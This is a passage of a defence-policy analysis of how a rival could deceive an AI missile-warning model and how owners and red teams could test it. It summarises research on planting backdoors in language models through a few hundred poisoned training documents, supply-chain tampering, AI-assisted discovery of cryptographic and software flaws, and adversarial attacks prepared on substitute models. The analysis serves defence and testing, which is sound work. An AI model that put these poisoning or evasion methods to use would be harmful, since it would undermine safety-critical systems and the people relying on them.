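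An attacker who cannot reach the model may still be able to add examples to its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many examples it would take to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

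The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For the largest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In a separate experiment, the researchers poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

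The figure of 250 is not a reliable guide for a warning model, because the experiments used only language models and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. A sensor classifier learns from labelled images or radar tracks, probably from far fewer examples than a language model, and perhaps goes over the same ones many times. In a set of 50,000 images, 250 poisoned ones would be 0.5 per cent, which careful staff might notice. Adding clean data may not dilute an attack, and this lesson is more useful to an owner than the figure itself, though researchers would need to test it on sensor data.

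A rival could get some examples into the data without entering any network, because satellites record what happens on its territory. American analysts would still label the data and would presumably label a missile launch correctly. The rival would then need a clean-label attack, in which every example looks normal and is correctly labeled but the examples together teach the model something false. Researchers have shown that such attacks work on image classifiers, but the rival would have to make the right subtle changes to an image using heat sources on the ground, which would be much harder.

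Poisoning also has a theoretical weakness that direct tampering lacks. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Kaneko proves that if the model can learn the rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with the same number can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot make the rule too hard for the defender to learn in this way without also making it too hard for the model. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

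To use this result, the defender needs inputs labeled by whether they contain the trigger. A rival that saved its trigger for a single attack would not provide any inputs containing it beforehand. The owner's training records might still include the poisoned examples, but the owner would not know which ones they were.

### Access to the training pipeline

The kind of backdoor a rival could plant depends on which part of the work it could reach. It could gain access by spying on contractors or recruiting an employee. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had allegedly sabotaged the training of a model there. They also report that the security company Wiz found flaws in two commercial AI platforms that exposed customers' private models or files.

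| What the rival can reach | What it could do | Controls that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the training data | Teach the model a backdoor through poisoned examples | Record where every example came from; have separate people check labels |
| A ready-made model that engineers adapt | Plant a backdoor that survives the adaptation | Train from scratch, or vet the supplier and its data |
| The training software or random numbers | Hide a backdoor that inspectors may be unable to find | Supply the random numbers independently; repeat the training elsewhere |
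| The finished model | Edit the parameters or swap the file | Compare a digital fingerprint of the file at every handover |

Engineers might use a ready-made model even for a secret system, because a model that already recognises shapes and edges needs less additional training data. The model's makers may have trained it on images from the public web. Large public image collections are often spread over many websites, and an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the images there.

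A red team that receives the finished model cannot undo any of this access. Even without knowing the trigger, the owner can apply controls that can make a backdoor less likely to get in and narrow the testers' task. For example, if the owner can show that a rival could have reached only some of the data labels, Kaneko's result rules out a cryptographically hidden backdoor inserted by that route.

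The owner could go further and require proof that a contractor ran the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods for this, but point out that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The owner would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training, since a contractor could use them to plant a backdoor while following every other step honestly. The proof would not show that the training data were clean.

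Retraining helps most when it starts from scratch. When Souly and colleagues continued to train some poisoned models on clean text, the backdoors weakened slowly and at different rates. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can rebuild any network so that ordinary further training does not change it. An owner who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious, but most natural forms of the signature backdoor also survive further training.

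Two organisations could train separate models on different data and compare their answers. As with two kinds of sensor, the protection depends on the two being independent, so shared software, staff or data would weaken it. Requiring both models to agree before raising an alarm would also make a launch easier to hide.

Controls can fail without anyone noticing. Customers who checked the source of the malicious SolarWinds updates would have found nothing wrong, because SolarWinds itself had sent them. A red team could test for such failures by trying to insert a harmless backdoor into a practice copy of the training pipeline. If the team succeeded, the owner would know which control to repair.

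## The HAWK signature scheme and the falling price of finding flaws with AI

The proofs about hidden backdoors assume that certain lattice problems are too hard for anyone to solve, which nobody has proved. Cryptographers trust such assumptions because capable people have attacked them for years without success. The owner of a warning model would need a similar record of failed attacks to argue that *C*, the cost of the cheapest successful attack on the model, exceeds *B*, the rival's budget. In July 2026 an AI model helped find a successful attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that relies on a different lattice problem.

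### Two years of expert review

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to resist forgery even by a future quantum computer. It disguises a very regular lattice, so that a forger would have to recognise two lattices as the same shape seen in different ways.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for new signature schemes in 2022, and HAWK's designers entered theirs. Experts tried to break it during two years and two rounds of public review. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on 14 May that HAWK was among the nine schemes still in contention, and it was the only one that used lattices. No product relied on HAWK yet.

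Nobody had broken HAWK in that time, but some researchers had come close. In 2024 Luo and colleagues broke an assumption behind the scheme, and the designers amended it. Then van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could recover a private key with roughly the square root of the expected work. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers. Nobody knew how to find such a symmetry, and NIST encouraged researchers to study that part of the scheme further.

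### Sixty hours with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK. One Anthropic researcher ran several copies of the model as agents, with mathematical software and access to published papers. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One agent rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees.

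HAWK builds its lattices from the powers of a single complex number. Earlier attacks on this type of problem used the symmetry that swaps each complex number with its mirror image. Mythos used the symmetry that reverses the sign of every odd power. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that comparing the secret key with its sign-reversed version gives a shortest vector in a lattice that anyone can calculate from the public key. This lattice has half as many dimensions as the one attackers searched before. An attacker who finds the vector can use van Gent and Pulles's method to turn it into a key for forging signatures.

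The work needed to find a shortest vector grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The table lists the estimated number of elementary logic operations needed to recover a key.

| Version | Designers' estimate | New attack, proven method | New attack, heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 | about 2^147 |

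For HAWK-512, the proven method cuts the work by a factor of 2^42, or about 4.4 trillion. A hypothetical machine doing a billion billion of these operations a second would have needed about 45 billion billion years before and would now need about ten million years, or about a month if the heuristic estimate is right. A real attack would take longer, because these figures leave out the time spent moving data in and out of memory. When Anthropic wrote that Mythos had cut HAWK's key strength in half, it meant the exponent, which cryptographers call bits of security. The exponent falls by close to half in the heuristic estimates and by 28 and 37 per cent in the proven ones.

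Straznickas and Weis recovered two keys for HAWK-256, a smaller version that the HAWK team had published as a target for attackers, but did not attempt HAWK-512. Each recovery took a few hours on one server.

Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later, according to a timeline by the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists the scheme as withdrawn. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency.

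### What HAWK's clean record was worth

For at least four weeks, Anthropic and HAWK's designers knew of an attack on the scheme while its public record remained clean. A state that had found the same attack would have had no reason to tell anyone. Similarly, a state could know of a flaw in a warning model whose testers have found nothing, and keep it secret.

Two years is also a short time to estimate a rate. If breaks came at a constant rate, two years without one would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate was below 1.5 a year. But the rate was not constant, because AI models joined the search.

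Earlier near misses were a better guide to HAWK's security than the absence of a break. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Ducas, one of the designers, counted three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and that van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing. A red team that fails to deceive a warning model could give the owner similar information by recording how far each attempt got and what stopped it.

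Others found weaker attacks on HAWK within weeks. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes one in an anonymous draft dated 17 July, which a researcher later said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced with little human guidance. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted another, in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, on 30 July. Their attack reduced the problem to three-quarters of its former dimension, while Mythos's reduced it to half. They may have hurried to publish after Anthropic's announcement. Even so, three attacks in about two months is far more overlap than studies of secret software flaws have found. Everyone could already learn from published work where to look, which would be less true for a secret warning model.

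The same model made much less progress against AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. In a week, also at a cost of about $100,000, it sped up an attack on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack still requires 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and the full cipher is unaffected. AES has been a standard since 2001 and has a large safety margin, whereas HAWK's designers deliberately pushed for efficiency and, Ducas said, "went one step too far". A long record and a wide margin together are therefore better evidence of security than two years in which no one found a flaw.

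*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* argues that the greater danger lies in designs that few people have examined, including private ciphers in defence products. Anthropic reported one supporting result, on a cipher for small devices called LEA. Mythos recovered keys for a version with 13 of LEA's 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best published attack on 13 rounds had required 2^98 pairs of messages. A warning model that only a few cleared testers had seen would have had even less scrutiny than LEA.

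The price of the HAWK attack does not carry over to a warning model. HAWK's full specification was public, and success was exactly defined as recovering a key that produces valid signatures, so the agents could try idea after idea and know at once when one worked. A rival with a stolen copy of a warning model could check whether the copy misreads a certain image, but not whether a real satellite would ever record that image. The $100,000 figure also leaves out the researcher's salary, the cost of training Mythos and the cost of any targets on which it failed. Anthropic described its strongest results, so the average cost of finding a comparable flaw is probably higher.

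### Finding software flaws and exploiting them

Most of a warning system is ordinary software, for which the evidence about AI is much broader. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, which means working out an input that uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the two skills separately, using the public evidence available in June.

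Mythos was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's index of about 15 benchmarks put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI attributes some apparent ties between GPT-5.5 and Mythos to comparisons with an early version of Mythos, or to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

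It is less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142 per cent above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free usage through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that other AI tools had already searched.

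*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) relays a count of more than 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Greig's *Google* (2026), a news story about Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), reports that attackers exploited 141 different flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. On an annual basis that is an increase of about two-thirds, so known exploitation has grown more slowly than disclosure. However, defenders can count only the attacks they notice, and a state may be holding back the best flaws it has found.

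Google's researchers attributed the increase in exploitation mainly to attacks on flaws that developers had already patched, rather than to a surge in zero-days. An AI model can identify a flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch. A warning system that contains commercial software is therefore exposed from the day the developer releases a patch until the system's operators install it, which could take months if the system has no spare equipment.

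### Repairs as the new bottleneck

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May 2026, and that checking, disclosing and patching now limited progress. For part of this work, Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that outside firms had checked 1,752 findings and judged 90.6 per cent of them real. Developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed to them. A patch took two weeks on average, so more were probably on the way, but some volunteer developers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

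In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. His criticism is fair, because outsiders cannot tell from totals how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

Patching quickly also carries risks. In November outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, among others, and Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that linked them to rushed patches. They also cite a report that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked. For a warning system, a hasty repair that disables a sensor could be worse than the flaw. If a red team finds 500 flaws and the owner can test and install only ten repairs a month, most of the flaws would still be unrepaired two years later, and the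 list of them would be valuable to a spy.

### AI tools for red teams and network defenders

AI could relieve the Pentagon's shortage of experienced red-team operators, since a researcher without specialist knowledge directed the attack on HAWK. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading AI models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (trying to break into a system) in less than three weeks. If a military red team could do the same, its three-week test would include about 17 times as much work. However, Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and its comparison was of effort rather than the share of flaws found. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers but said that the model had not revealed any entirely new classes of flaw.

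People still have to check the results. Mythos took a week to find its attack on AES, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. On a classified system, only cleared staff could check the results, and the AI model would have to run on a classified network.

Military defenders can also use AI agents to watch networks and respond to intruders. The 2024 event for AI-enabled attackers and defenders at a Navy laboratory was an early trial. An agent would not grow used to a warning light that is always red, as some operators in GAO's audit had. Like other improvements in monitoring, an agent could raise *C* but would not stop a rival from searching a stolen copy. It would also add to the attack surface, because an intruder might deceive it or take over its privileges.

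### Machine-checked proofs as an alternative to testing

A red team can test only some inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover every input of a certain kind. In formal verification, engineers state a property a program should have, such as never reading outside its own memory, and prove that the code has it. A small, trusted program then checks each step of the proof.

Formal verification has taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models could greatly reduce that work by writing both the proof and any repairs the code needs.

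Suppose a program in a warning system reads messages of up to 1,000 bytes from a radar. There are more than 256^1000 possible messages, so no team could try them all, but one proof could show that none of them makes the program crash. The proof would hold against a rival with ten years and a far better AI model, because a true theorem has no exceptions to find. For that one property, the owner would no longer need to compare *C* with *B*.

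A proof guarantees only the stated property. The proof about the radar program covers crashes on messages of up to 1,000 bytes, but not longer messages or wrong answers. If it assumes that the program does one thing at a time, it does not cover a version that does several things at once. The program would also accept a well-formed message describing a nonexistent missile.

People can also state the wrong property. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), warns that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, which experts often have to check. Proofs that only humans have checked may also contain errors in reasoning. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that an AI model found an error in the published security proof of an encryption scheme called KINDI and then built a working attack. Machine checking would have guarded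 against that error, but not against a badly chosen definition of security.

The warning model itself is the hardest part to verify with proofs, because nobody can define exactly how every missile launch looks to a satellite. Engineers can prove that small changes to a given image will not change the model's answer, but they cannot prove that the answer is right for every launch. Proofs are best suited to the software around the model, and using them there could free a red team to spend its three weeks on deception.

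### Whether cheap search favours the tester or the rival

Optimists about AI-assisted testing argue that it removes the red team's main disadvantage, lack of time. The owner has the source code and can search it before the system enters service, fix the flaws it finds and search again with each new AI model. The rival first has to steal the software. If the software contains a limited number of flaws that such tools can find, the owner could remove nearly all of them before the rival starts. The curl result fits this view, since a stronger model found almost nothing in code that earlier tools had searched.

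Pessimists reply that the rival gets the same tools. If AI makes both sides 17 times as productive in the earlier model of a system with 270 flaws, the owner's three-week test leads to 57 repairs instead of 19. But one rival team would find its first remaining flaw in less than a day, compared with two days if neither side had AI, and over ten years the rival would find nearly all of the 213 flaws left after the repairs. Faster search helps the owner in this example only if the owner searches for much longer than three weeks or has better tools than the rival.

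A state attacker might have better tools than the red team. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, and a state could keep its strongest model secret. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that they can no longer keep powerful hacking models out of hostile hands. Tools also improve quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute thought AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Doubling every 4.7 months would increase abilities almost sixfold in a year, so a test using one year's best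 model could be weak evidence a year later.

An owner could find out which view fits a particular system by running each new AI model on the same repaired code with the same budget. If successive models found fewer serious flaws, and models from different companies found the same ones, that would support the optimists. If every new model found serious flaws its predecessor missed, as Mythos did in some heavily tested programs, the owner should expect a rival's secret model to do so too. The owner could also run last year's model on last year's code and measure what share of the flaws discovered since then it misses. This would give a rough idea of how much a one-year lead in AI would help an attacker, but only intelligence agencies could estimate whether the rival has such a lead.

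## What a rival must learn and rehearse before it could deceive a warning model

A rival with ten years and strong AI tools still needs something to practise on. The government's red team can test the warning model itself, put false tracks into a practice copy, watch how real operators respond, and fail as often as it likes. The rival may be able to do none of this, and the attack could be its first full attempt against the live system. Comparing the red team's three weeks with the rival's ten years may therefore exaggerate the rival's advantage.

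Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, made a similar argument about NC3 as a whole. An attacker would need long reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the enemy's systems, enough rehearsal to satisfy its own commanders, and a prediction of how the enemy's staff would cope when equipment failed. Hackers have to tailor almost every operation to its target, whereas physicists can test one warhead design and build many copies. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iranian uranium enrichment, took many years to prepare, and Lindsay expected an attack on a working nuclear deterrent to be harder still.

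These obstacles would take up much of the rival's time but would not necessarily eliminate its advantage. If 90 per cent of the rival's labour went into espionage, practice models and staying hidden, its 170-fold advantage over a three-week test would fall to 17-fold.

Uncertainty about whether an input will deceive the model may hinder the rival more than lost time does. A red team finds out within seconds, but a rival without the model may not find out until it attacks, when a mistake could lead to nuclear war.

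### Attacks prepared on a substitute model

A rival that cannot get the warning model could train a similar one, develop an attack against it and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the original. No public study has tested transfer on a missile-warning model, but several have tested it with radar, infrared or satellite data.

In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked nine models that identify types of radar jamming. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) covers three models that detect objects in paired visible and infrared images. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six models that find changes between satellite images taken at different times. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on models that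 recognise military vehicles in radar images.

| Task | Success with full access to the target | Success with only a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying radar jamming (Xing and colleagues) | 85% | 67% on average |
| Detecting objects in visible and infrared images (*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*) | 64–91% | 59–91% |
| Finding changes in satellite images (Yu and colleagues) | 88% | 4% on average, 27% at most |
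| Recognising vehicles in radar images (Lemeire and colleagues) | 69% for the main model | Up to 77%, but less with most substitutes |

The difference between the two columns shows how much keeping a model secret protects it. Secrecy gave the visible and infrared detectors little protection, since the success rate of attacks prepared on another detector was at most about ten percentage points lower than that of attacks prepared with full access. For the satellite-image models, secrecy stopped nearly every attack.

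Part of this contrast arises because Xing and colleagues designed their method to transfer, while Yu and colleagues used a standard attack and made no special effort to help it transfer. Xing and colleagues' method did better than eight earlier methods, which averaged between 30 and 57 per cent. Yu and colleagues warn that their low average is not evidence of security, because they did not test better substitutes or let the attacker query the target. Their highest rate, 27 per cent, was between two models that shared the component that first processes the image.

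The jamming result may overstate how well an outsider could do, because the nine models apparently all learned from the same simulated data. Success also varied from 43 to 77 per cent depending on which types of neural network the attacker and the target used. The researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology, so military researchers in at least one nuclear-armed state are openly studying whether attacks transfer between radar models.

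To study what an attacker would most need to know, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of faked faces. They tried two methods of attack, each developed on a substitute model and then used against the target. With an average substitute, the methods succeeded 7 and 20 per cent of the time. The first method gained 22 percentage points when the substitute had the same network design as the target. The second gained about 20 points when both models had the same initial training or had learned from the same fakes. A leak of the training data, or just the name of the network design, could therefore help a rival that never sees the warning model itself.

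In the same study, Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as vulnerable if any of the attacks prepared on many substitutes deceived the target. By this measure success reached 64 per cent, even when no substitute had the target's exact design or its full training data. But a rival can find out which attack works only by rehearsing on the target and seeing its answers. A rival that cannot query the warning model would have to choose an attack blindly, so its chances would be closer to those of an attack prepared on an average substitute. A red team has the model and could calculate both success rates for its owner.

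An owner may give away much of this information by starting from a public model. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) studied speech recognition systems that organisations build by training a public model further on private recordings. They prepared attacks using only the public model and never queried the private systems. The attacks raised the private systems' average word error rate, roughly the share of words they get wrong, from 16 to 93 per cent. Even 1,000 hours of additional training speech did not remove the problem. A special kind of training cut the error rate under attack to 28 per cent, but the researchers had to extend this defence after finding that an attacker who knew about it could train a substitute model in the same way.

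The success of attacks on models that interpret thermal images varies widely, which suggests that a rival would be taking a large risk if it trusted a success rate measured on its own substitute for the warning model. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes an attack on nine pedestrian detectors. Its success ranged from 13 to 97 per cent across detectors and sets of images, even though the researchers tuned it separately for each combination. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), the average success of attacks on three of the models tested ranged from 21 to 65 per cent when the researchers moved the attacks to a different set of images. The percentages themselves do not apply to missile warning, because a person standing near a camera looks nothing like a rocket seen from orbit.

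### Thefts from contractors

Stealing the model would remove most of this uncertainty, because the rival could then rehearse in private. No one is publicly known to have stolen a missile-warning model, but an engineer has stolen designs for the sensors that would feed one.

Chenguang Gong joined a research and development company near Los Angeles in January 2023 to manage the design of circuits for its infrared sensors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, he copied more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices between about 30 March and 26 April. The files included blueprints for sensors meant to detect nuclear missile launches from space. He copied more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job with a competitor. He pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets, and in November 2025 a judge sentenced him to 46 months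 in prison.

Prosecutors said Gong had a long history of taking technology to benefit China's military, and he had repeatedly applied to Chinese government programmes that recruit experts. The case shows that an insider could remove such designs, but the department's announcement gives no evidence that the sensor files reached China.

The copying took about four weeks, slightly longer than the hypothetical red team's test. ClearanceJobs' *How One Engineer Fed U.S. Military Tech to China* (2025) reports that the theft was discovered when a technician noticed an unauthorised flash drive in Gong's work computer. If this theft was discovered by chance, others may have gone unnoticed.

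Sensor blueprints could help a rival simulate the images that a satellite records, but the rival would need the model file or the training data to learn how a model interprets those images. An image classifier can be small enough to fit on a flash drive, so stealing one might take minutes. The state intruders who stayed inside networks for years would have had ample time to copy one.

DOT&E, the test office, reported in *FY19 Cybersecurity* that red teams in exercises had used stolen passwords to move across military networks and take important operational information "at will". The teams then helped the force playing the enemy use that information, which showed that a real adversary could severely disrupt American missions.

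A rival with a complete copy of the model might still lack the software that prepares data for it or the thresholds that trigger an alert, and could not learn from the copy how a particular crew would react.

### What a rival can learn from ordinary launches

A rival can learn some things without stealing anything. It knows exactly when and where it launches its own rockets, and if it has warning satellites of its own, it can record how those launches look in infrared. It could train a substitute for the warning model on those recordings. It can also calculate the viewing angle of any satellite that stays above one point on the equator.

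Lemeire and colleagues' simulated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time when the attacker did not know the radar's viewing angle and up to 99 per cent when the attacker knew it exactly. A randomised version of the same deception worked only 7 per cent of the time, so practice on a model accounted for most of the success. These figures are for imaging radar, which differs from the radars that track missiles, and Lemeire and colleagues knew of no physical demonstration of such an attack.

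A rival would find it much harder to learn how the American model had interpreted a launch, because the model's output stays inside the warning chain. Governments announce some of the missile tests they detect, but an announcement does not reveal how confident the model was or whether analysts overruled it. Without an announcement, the rival cannot tell whether the system missed the launch or officials chose to say nothing.

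Automated attacks usually depend on far more feedback than a rival could get from its own launches. The search in *Thermal Topology Collapse* tried about 550 candidate designs on many images each and received a confidence score every time. A state that made 50 space launches a year would need 11 years to try 550 variations once each, and it would receive no scores. Each attempt would also give the warning model's owner a recording that analysts could study and engineers could add to the training data.

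This obstacle would largely disappear if the rival could read the alerts on American networks, because it could then compare each of its launches with the system's response. It would not need to change data or disrupt anything, so defenders who look mainly for sabotage might miss the intrusion.

### Several sensors and human judgement

To fake a launch convincingly, a rival has to deceive several sensors and the analysts who check them, as well as the warning model. Infrared sensors and radars would have to report the same number of missiles on matching paths, and the deception would have to last while analysts compared the reports with other intelligence. Without rehearsing, the rival could not know its chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has a 67 per cent chance of deceiving each kind of sensor and that analysts reject half of the false tracks that reach them. If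 these chances are independent, the attack succeeds about 22 per cent of the time (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.5).

The same rule can make a real attack easier to hide. Nuño and Standley, writing in War on the Rocks, describe a "silent sensor syndrome" in the American system for detecting nuclear explosions. If the ground software waits for several sensors to agree, it becomes less likely to report a real explosion. With three independent sensors that each detect 90 per cent of events, all three will report an event 73 per cent of the time (0.9^3). If an attacker cuts one sensor's rate to 50 per cent, the figure falls to about 41 per cent. If a report from any one sensor is enough, the same interference lowers the chance of detection only from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent, but the system would produce more false alarms.

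Agreement between sensors also protects less if the same software processes their data. The detectors in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* each used two kinds of image, yet a single attack could deceive them because they relied heavily on the two images matching. An owner could preserve more of the protection by analysing infrared and radar data separately and showing the operator both results.

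People may know things that a model does not, such as whether a rival has any reason to attack that day, but this knowledge can lead them to reject a correct warning. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, two American radar operators detected more than 50 approaching aircraft and checked their equipment for faults. They reported the aircraft and were told they were friendly bombers. Nuño and Standley think a similar mistake could happen today, because nuclear exercises usually begin with rising political tension and many operators do not believe an attack would come without it. They also suggest an enemy could arrange false alarms to make operators reluctant to report a real attack.

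In a crisis the bias may reverse, and operators who expect an attack might accept a false warning that they would have questioned a month earlier. Commanders might also have less time to check it. Lindsay notes that nuclear warning systems have produced hundreds of false alarms, perhaps thousands, and that none has led to a launch, but leaves open whether this is due to luck or to reliable organisations. The record is encouraging, but unlike an accidental error, a deliberate deception might be designed to pass an analyst's checks.

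### Updates that spoil attacks and tests

A rival that steals a model gets the version in use at the time, which the owner may later replace. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), attacks prepared on an image classifier succeeded far less often after engineers updated it to recognise 30 more categories. The paper also presents attacks designed to survive updates, which raised the average success rate by about 31 percentage points after much larger updates.

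Retraining a model with new random numbers would probably protect it less than changing its training data or network design. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that attacks prepared on one version of a malware detector were weaker against a retrained version but still worked. Attacks prepared on several versions were nearly as effective as those prepared on the target itself. A rival that had stolen the training data and software could train those versions itself.

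Updates help most when the owner can replace models faster than the rival can prepare attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the owner replaces the model every 12 months and the rival needs nine months to obtain each version and prepare an attack on it. The rival then has a working attack for three months of the year. If the owner replaces the model every six months, the rival never has one. But if AI tools cut the rival's preparation to two months, it has a working attack two-thirds of the time even with six-month updates.

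Replacing the model also makes the red team's results out of date. The team can quickly rerun its old attacks to see whether known weaknesses have returned, but finding new ones takes fresh work. An owner that replaced the model every six months and tested each version for three weeks would do six weeks of testing a year, but each version would enter service after at most three weeks of testing.

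Lindsay points out that access prepared in peacetime also loses its value in war, because armed forces switch to settings they have held in reserve and replace damaged equipment. The owner of a warning system could similarly keep a second model for emergencies, which a rival would have had less chance to study. To build a record of its performance on real launches, the owner would have to run it in the background and keep its output secret.

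### Secrecy on both sides

Keeping a warning model secret raises *C*, the cost of the cheapest successful attack, for an outsider. But the rival also works in secret, so the owner does not know whether the rival has a copy, how closely its substitutes resemble the original or how often its attacks succeed on them. The owner could see as little suspicious activity on its own networks in a year when the rival stole the model as in a year when the rival made no progress.

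The owner can still measure how much its security depends on secrecy by giving different red teams different information. One team could start with public sources, another with the training data and a third with the complete model. If only the team with the complete model succeeds, the owner knows it should replace the model as soon as it suspects a theft. If the team with public sources also succeeds, secrecy gives little protection.

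This comparison would need more than three weeks. A team that begins with public sources has to collect data and build substitutes for the model before it can start attacking, while a team with the complete model can attack on the first day. If the team using public sources fails after three weeks, the owner has learned very little about a rival that could continue for ten years.

### What a state would gain

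A state might want to suppress a warning to destroy missiles and bombers on the ground before the other side could launch them. It would gain less against a country with missile submarines at sea, which could retaliate even if the warning came too late. The attacker's survival would depend on a deception it had never fully rehearsed.

A false warning seems even less attractive to a nuclear rival, since it could provoke a launch against that rival. The rival might still use minor false alarms to wear operators down or learn how they respond. A third country could try to make two enemies fight each other, but Lindsay doubts that it could expect to benefit from a nuclear war, and few countries would have the skill to try.

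Analysts disagree about whether any state would take such risks. Lindsay thinks a surprise attack in peacetime "strains credibility" because of the consequences for the attacker. Nuño and Standley argue that such a severe attack deserves attention even if it is unlikely, and that cyber operations could make a surprise attack more tempting by adding to the victim's confusion. They disagree partly about how much confidence a leader would have in an attack that nobody had tried before.

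States have at least prepared to interfere with each other's nuclear forces. Lindsay cites Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces, and reports that the United States may have manipulated data in North Korean missile systems. These cases show an interest in disabling an enemy's weapons or communications. That is some evidence that a state would want to suppress a warning, but very little evidence that it would want to create a false one.

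Lindsay considers every route from a cyber operation to nuclear war very unlikely, but is most concerned about one that could begin during a crisis. A state that had secretly disabled its enemy's nuclear command system could not use this as a threat, because the enemy would repair the system once it knew. The attacker would expect to win a war and the enemy would still trust its own forces, so neither would have a reason to back down. Even if the attack had failed, a leader who wrongly believed that the enemy would receive no warning might take the same risks. A rival that had practised only on a substitute model would be especially likely to make this mistake.

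Reconnaissance could be dangerous too. An intruder who only wants to study a warning system needs much the same access as one who plans to disable it. If defenders discovered the intruder during a crisis, they might conclude that an attack was about to begin.
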